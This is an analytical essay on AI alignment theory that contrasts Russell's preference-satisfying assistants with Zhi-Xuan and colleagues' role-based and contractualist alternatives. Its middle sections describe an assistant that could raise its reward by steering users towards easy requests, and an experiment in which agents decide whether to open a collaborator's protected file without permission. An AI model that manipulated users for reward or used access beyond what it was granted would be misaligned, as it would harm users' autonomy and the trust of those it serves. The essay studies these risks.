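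When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the indifferent and greedy explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so a preference for shorter explanations cannot separate a reward from its opposite. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the indifferent and greedy ones because it must specify how strong each bias is, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it cannot get from observation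 alone.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid the problem. This fails if resource rationality means only a preference for planners that compute little. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that their result still holds when they count computing time. For example, the indifferent planner needs no more computing time than the policy itself.

The suggestion works better if resource rationality means that people use their limited resources *to pursue their goals*. That rules out the reversed planner, which works against the goal, and the indifferent planner, which ignores it. But this definition assumes that people pursue their goals, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. It also fails to rule out the greedy explanation, in which a person wants only to do exactly what they do. Such a person makes no mistakes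 and hardly needs to think, so they are perfectly resource-rational.

To exclude that person, the designer must also restrict what people can want. SIPS does so with a short list of possible goals, such as three gems. The designer's other assumptions also affect the answer. In the fork example, lowering the assumed chance of an oversight from 40 per cent to 10 would lower the probability of A after one step left from 38 per cent to 15. Resource rationality can therefore be part of a solution, but it requires assumptions about goals and about how often people err.

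Evidence about how someone reasons could also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a strong hand and a confident opponent, Bob. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he looks confident. Calling fits both explanations, though the rewards are opposites. Someone who knew whether Alice had relied on her cards or on Bob's confidence could tell which she wanted.

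### Preferences with gaps

So far, the machine's task has been to find a goal or ranking that the person already has. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that sometimes the person has no such ranking. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may not prefer either option to the other, yet not think the two equally good. Preferences that leave such pairs unranked are called incomplete.

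A small improvement can distinguish a gap from a tie. Suppose the second country now offers a slightly better salary. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra money would settle the matter, but a person with incomplete preferences could still be stuck. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each option one number, and two numbers are either equal or unequal. Two numbers for each option can do it. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

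| | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Emigrate | 1 | 7 |
| Emigrate with the better salary | 1 | 8 |

The third option is better than the second, since it has more security and as much freedom. Neither offers both more security and more freedom than staying, so staying remains unranked against them. The paper also suggests giving each option a range of utilities instead of a single value.

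A machine that assumes people can rank all their options will misinterpret a choice between options they cannot rank. If a person emigrates, it will infer that they probably value security above freedom, when they may just have had to choose. How an assistant should act when a person's preferences don't determine what to do is a separate question about the assistant's role.

A defender of utility functions could reply that the person has a complete ranking but doesn't know it yet. If so, more information or reflection should eventually settle the choice, whereas a real gap in the ranking could remain however much the person learned. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. An approximation may still be good enough for a narrow task such as fetching a gem. They accept that rewards and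 utilities are useful because they summarise preferences compactly, and say that any replacement should do the same.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

In their own model of human choice, preferences come from reasons and values. The person first *evaluates* the options, judging each separately by every value that matters, such as freedom or security. They then *commensurate*, weighing these judgments against one another as far as they can. This weighing may depend on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, they *decide* on an action using whatever ranking results.

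With the scores above, someone who insists on a security score of at least 5 will emigrate, while someone who puts freedom before everything else will stay. A single utility score would conceal that they agree about what each country offers and differ only in how they weigh it. People don't need to go through all three stages every time, because they can store the results of earlier choices as habits.

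The paper proposes this model but reports no experiment that tests it. The model would also make inference harder. A machine that watched someone emigrate would have to infer their judgments, how they weigh them and how they decide, all from the same behaviour that already fits too many explanations. The paper acknowledges that decisions alone may not reveal enough. It suggests that language models, which learn from text how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", could supply some of the missing knowledge.

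### What rewards can express and what machines can learn

The standard reward function also cannot take account of the past unless the present state records it, because it adds up a reward *R*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. Returning a book on Friday means something different if you promised on Monday to return it, but the reward is the same unless the state includes the promise.

In the online discussion of philosophical pluralism, another researcher replied that alignment researchers often define rewards over whole histories, which can express almost any view. Xuan agreed that such rewards could express this much, but answered that a machine might still fail to learn a value or apply it properly in new situations. For example, Xuan thought deep reinforcement learning agents were unlikely to learn a robust concept of a promise without a built-in tendency towards suitable structures,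 such as logical formulas about what must happen over time. A designer could define rewards over those formulas, but Xuan thought this would no longer be "reward" in the usual sense. They also worried that talk of rewards obscures how people's goals fit together, since many goals are steps in larger plans and people can give reasons for them.

Xuan linked the point about learning to Armstrong's result, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* illustrates the link with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function over whole histories could explain this as a preference for apples. Another could assign 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing about the next trip to the shop. The example about promises has weakened since Xuan gave it, because language models now learn a good deal about promises from text,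 without any built-in temporal logic. The problem with the apples remains, because the purchases fit both functions, however capable the machine that observes them.

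## Standards for the role of assistant instead of the user's preferences

An assistant that understood someone's preferences perfectly would still need a rule for what to do with them. Russell's first principle is to satisfy them as fully as possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this principle for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people usually know how much money or time better quality is worth to them. They reject it for a general assistant that serves someone in many parts of life for years.

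### Preferences that change and depend on others

Sometimes people's preferences change because they learn something, and an assistant can allow for this by aiming at what the person would want if they knew more. Other changes don't leave people better informed, as when they take up an art in order to come to love it, drift away from old commitments, or get used to oppressive conditions. An assistant that served only someone's current preferences might shift them in ways the person would regret. One that served their past, present and future preferences together would have to decide how much each counts, which the preferences themselves don't settle.

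Preferences also depend on other people. A parent wants their child to be well, and a feminist wants to uphold a norm of equality. An assistant could include these influences in its model of the person. But people also learn from social pressure to want things that are bad for them, and the assistant could not tell from the model which influences to respect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Russell's book as an example of work that targets self-regarding preferences, meaning preferences about what is best for oneself alone. The book doesn't fit that description. Russell writes that human preferences "certainly extend to the well-being of others", and gives a model in which Alice's utility is her own well-being plus *a* times Bob's, where *a* is how much she cares about him. Bob's utility is his own well-being plus *b* times Alice's. A machine that maximises the sum of the two utilities therefore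 maximises

(1 + *b*) × Alice's well-being + (1 + *a*) × Bob's well-being

If *b* is 0.5 and Alice doesn't care about Bob, her well-being counts one and a half times as much as his. Russell admits that this may look unfair, though Bob doesn't mind in his model. If Alice is a sadist and *a* is −0.5, Bob's well-being counts for half. Russell thinks designers could reasonably give such malice no weight, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed. He is less sure about envy and pride, which are common, hard to tell apart from weak caring, and perhaps necessary for self-esteem.

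Russell also discusses preference change at length. He thinks any useful machine will affect what people want, so designers cannot simply forbid such influence. He suggests that machines learn which processes of change people accept, such as travel, debate or time alone to think. So Russell and his critics see many of the same problems, and differ mainly over what should settle them. Russell mostly appeals to further preferences, in this case about how preferences change, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to standards of conduct that don't come from one person's wishes. But Russell does something similar when he discounts sadistic preferences, which a plain sum would count.

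### The incentive to steer the user

A general assistant works in many contexts, meaning the different tasks and instructions that people give it. A designer might give it a reward *R*(*s*, *c*) that depends on both the state *s* and the context *c*, so that users can change its goal by changing the context. But if the assistant maximises total reward over time, it can also increase its reward by influencing the context. Suppose it receives 5 per step on easy requests and 2 on hard ones. Over ten steps, steering the user from hard requests to easy ones raises its total from 20 to 50, or to 45 if the persuasion takes up one step with no reward.

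Russell describes the same incentive in social media. An algorithm that maximises clicks can get more clicks by making its users easier to predict than by learning what they already like.

As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt Elliott Thornley's work on machines that don't resist shutdown. They propose that the assistant rank all outcomes that share a sequence of contexts, but not outcomes whose sequences differ. With ten hard requests, it prefers a total of 20 to a total of 15. But it has no preference between 20 from ten hard requests and 50 from ten easy ones. Those two outcomes are unranked rather than tied, so raising the 50 to 51 would not make it prefer the easy requests.

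The gap removes a reason to steer the user, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason not to. An assistant with no preference between two sequences might still pick the one that involves steering, so it needs a further rule for such choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that such an assistant would have no reliable tendency to favour some contexts over others. They also think it is unclear how to build preferences with such gaps into a system at scale.

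They concede that the gap may be unnecessary, because uncertainty about the objective, as in CIRL, might also remove the incentive. In another invented example, the assistant has no fixed reward and is trying to estimate what requests are worth to the user. Easy requests are worth 5 a step. Hard ones are worth 2 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, an average of 4, so an assistant that had to decide alone would steer the user towards easy requests. But a user who knows what the requests are worth will pick the better kind, which brings an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4 a step. Over ten steps that makes 64, compared with 50 from steering.

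As in the off-switch game, the assistant does better by letting the human choose. This argument fails if the assistant's steering changes what the user wants, because a user who has come to prefer easy requests will choose them and seem to confirm that the assistant was right.

### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should follow the normative standard for its role, which is to behave as a good assistant would. They suggest four qualities of a good assistant and leave society to decide the full standard. The emigration choice, between freedom with a risk of poverty and security without freedom, shows what these qualities could mean in practice.

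A good assistant doesn't presume to know what the person wants. This keeps Russell's principle of uncertainty, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the CIRL paper for it. They go a little further by asking the assistant to be wary of assuming that preferences in one context hold in another, even to the point of not assigning probabilities. For example, someone who always buys the cheapest groceries hasn't shown that they would give up political freedom for a higher salary.

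The assistant also leaves hard choices to the person. For someone deciding which country to live in, it can compare rents and wages, explain the visa rules and find accounts by people who have made the move, but it doesn't pretend to know which country is better. This conflicts with Russell's view, which treats hard choices as cases of uncertainty. A school leaver choosing between life as a librarian and life as a coal miner may not know whether they would mind coal dust or how long the mine will last. But Russell thinks that if they could watch a full film of each life, they would often have a clear preference, and that the machine should learn to predict it.

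Russell's assistant would probably treat the emigrant much as the role standard requires while its predictions are weak. If it became 95 per cent sure that they would prefer the life in which they stayed, it would have a reason to push them towards staying, but the role standard would still require it to leave the decision to them. A defender of Russell could reply that people also prefer to make such decisions themselves, so an assistant that satisfied all their preferences would not push them either.

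The assistant should respect the person's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and let those values develop. If the person asks it to book a one-way flight after a bad day, it could mention the political work they have called the most important thing in their life. It may help them explore life abroad, but it must not coax them into caring less about politics to make the move easier. If they emigrate and then gradually stop caring about politics, the standard gives less guidance, because the change could be growth or resignation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit there is no obvious way to tell legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. They cite a 2024 paper on the problem that their co-author Micah Carroll wrote with Russell and others.

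Finally, a good assistant respects other people. It might bring up a parent who depends on the emigrant's care, and it would refuse to forge a sponsor's signature. These aims can conflict. Reminding someone of their values just as they are about to book a flight may pressure them over a choice that is theirs to make, and the proposal doesn't rank the aims.

### Who writes the standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI companies already train language models to meet standards for the role of assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score well. Companies often call this alignment with human preferences. But the raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what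 they want for themselves, so their preferences are evidence about a standard.

In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Xuan adds that developers don't fully maximise the learned reward anyway. They also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, because they know the reward is only a rough proxy for what people care about.

This describes the raters' task well, but the reward model still compresses all the standards into one score. In a 2022 talk in Singapore, Xuan had made that complaint about OpenAI's work to make GPT-3 less toxic. A screenwriter may need toxic lines for a character, and a ranking of texts from better to worse doesn't record why one is worse or for what purpose.

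Today AI companies write the standards. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave and lets developers and users direct a model within limits that OpenAI sets. The Model Spec is a standard for a role, as Xuan and their co-authors recommend, but they want everyone with a stake in such standards to help decide what they contain. Xuan argued in the interview that people can borrow some standards from human assistants, but that society must work out the rest because the AI assistant's role is a new kind of role.

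### Adding up many people's preferences

An assistant that respects other people needs some way to weigh their interests against its user's. One answer is to add up everyone's utilities. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, this is the only consistent answer. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers *x* to *y* whenever everyone does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum,

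*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

with fixed weights. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would become should assign each the same probability.

According to his slides, posted by the Future of Life Institute, Russell also proved with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai that when people's beliefs differ, the weights should shift towards those whose predictions turn out to be correct. In 2020, Fickinger and colleagues extended the assistance game to several people, as a multi-principal assistance game.

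Russell acknowledges problems with a machine that cares equally about everyone. His example is a household robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he suggests that it would need some loyalty to its owner. He also considers the old objection that nobody can compare one person's pleasures and pains with another's. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors.

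Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more doubtful, since even one person may be unable to rank their own options. They also think the plan is impractical. A single machine that planned for all of humanity would face the Austrian economists' objection to central planning, that no planner can gather and process enough information. The companies and governments able to build such a machine would also have no incentive to make it impartial.

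Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, had raised a related objection, that human values are too diverse to reduce to one scheme. In *Human-Compatible AI*, he printed Russell's reply that a machine that maximises the sum of utilities already respects this diversity. If an action affects only Chinese people, the machine will follow their preferences, and likewise for Americans. When the two groups' preferences conflict, someone must make a trade-off, whether a machine, the UN or God.

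Russell's reply to Gardels is also relevant to Xuan. It shows that adding up utilities doesn't impose one culture's values on everyone, but it doesn't explain how to add up incomplete preferences or who should choose the weights.

### Agreement instead of a sum

Xuan's alternative is contractualist alignment. In the 2022 talk they proposed that people decide together what roles AI systems should play and what norms should govern each role. An energy grid might have to be fair as well as efficient, a hiring program must not discriminate, and a personal assistant should protect its user's privacy and refuse to help them abuse others. Xuan compared this to a passage in the *Analects* in which Confucius describes good government as the lord, minister, father and son each acting as their role requires. However, they thought people should define their own roles rather than copy those of imperial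 China.

The 2024 paper stresses the practical advantages. Self-interested people can accept an arrangement that benefits each of them. A machine has to learn only a limited set of norms instead of everyone's preferences, and people don't have to agree on how to rank every possible outcome.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, give one way to make the ideal precise. Xuan is among the co-authors, and the group revised the paper in 2026. For each arrangement, they take what each person would gain compared with having no agreement, and multiply these gains together. The best arrangement has the largest product. Some invented gains for two neighbours show how this differs from a sum:

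| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 12 | −1 | 11 | – |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Plan 1 has the highest sum, but Ben would refuse it because he would do better with no agreement. Of the plans that both would accept, Plan 3 has the larger product. Using the product also avoids having to compare scales. If Ben's utility were measured in units a tenth of the size, his gains would become −10, 10 and 40. Plan 3 would then have the highest sum instead of Plan 1, but it would still have the larger product. The formula still needs a utility function for each person, though, which Xuan and their co-authors had questioned in 2024. Levine and colleagues note that a designer could use a different ideal, such as an arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject.

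Since the people affected can rarely all negotiate, Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate the result. A system could bring people together to bargain, simulate the bargain, or apply a rule that stands in for earlier bargains. It should choose the method with the highest expected product of gains, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. This brings back the problem of scales, because changing the units of Ben's utility changes the product but not the penalty.

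The researchers tested the idea on four language models. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide whether to break a common rule, for example by opening a research collaborator's protected file when the agent can't reach the collaborator to ask. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the 120 easy cases, it would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly.

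The models did almost perfectly on the easy cases whatever the prompt. On the hard cases, they did badly when told to follow rules and almost perfectly when told to simulate a bargain, but simulating a bargain took far more text. Telling them to choose between these two methods gave a compromise between accuracy and length, and helped most with the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Asking only for a decision took very little text and worked reasonably well.

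The experiment shows that prompts can change how models weigh such cases, but not that the people affected would accept the decisions. The researchers labelled the cases themselves and defined the right answer to a hard case as the one that bargaining would produce, which favoured the bargaining prompt. Simulating an agreement also doesn't mean that anyone has consented to it, and a model that overestimates a collaborator's goodwill will open files it should have left alone.

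### Learning norms and reaching agreement

Machines also need to learn the norms people already follow. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). As The Cognitive Revolution describes it, their simulated agents look for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. If others repeatedly pass up resources they could take, an agent may infer that a rule forbids taking them and begin to follow it. Later generations learn the rule too, which can prevent problems such as overfishing.

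Agents that learn in this way could also learn bad norms. In the online discussion of the 2022 talk, one commenter warned that 60 per cent of the public might agree to exploit the other 40 per cent, while requiring unanimity might mean that nothing ever passed. Xuan said there that AI systems should follow what people would agree to after free and equal deliberation, not whatever society does now. The systems could suggest changes to norms, but people would decide whether to adopt them.

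The 2024 paper offers more specific protections. Designers could give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, or let copyright holders veto the copying of their work even if most users would enjoy the results. More generally, they could require reasons that nobody can reasonably reject. But someone must decide which objections are reasonable, and a majority could control that decision too.

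People may also fail to agree on any norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine can follow norms that people *would* agree to, and that groups can run their own systems if those systems hardly affect anyone else. They also argue that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's gains and losses, as the utilitarian approach requires. These replies are weakest for systems that could seriously harm outsiders, where disagreement is most dangerous. For those systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

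Another commenter doubted that the social sciences are advanced enough to design new roles, and argued that the Confucian example counted against Xuan because China had struggled to adapt its institutions to the challenge from industrial Europe. Xuan answered a similar worry, that norms made for humans might not work for machines. They expected AI mostly to help people with existing tasks at first, so that existing laws could apply while people adjusted them gradually. Xuan conceded that this was a big "if", but thought a sudden transition would cause even more trouble for an approach based on preferences. In the 2024 interview, they guessed that AI was at least a decade or two from being able to automate most of today's industrial economy, and doubted that it would come close to automating science by 2028. AI has since advanced faster than those doubts suggested, which leaves less time for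 gradual adjustment.
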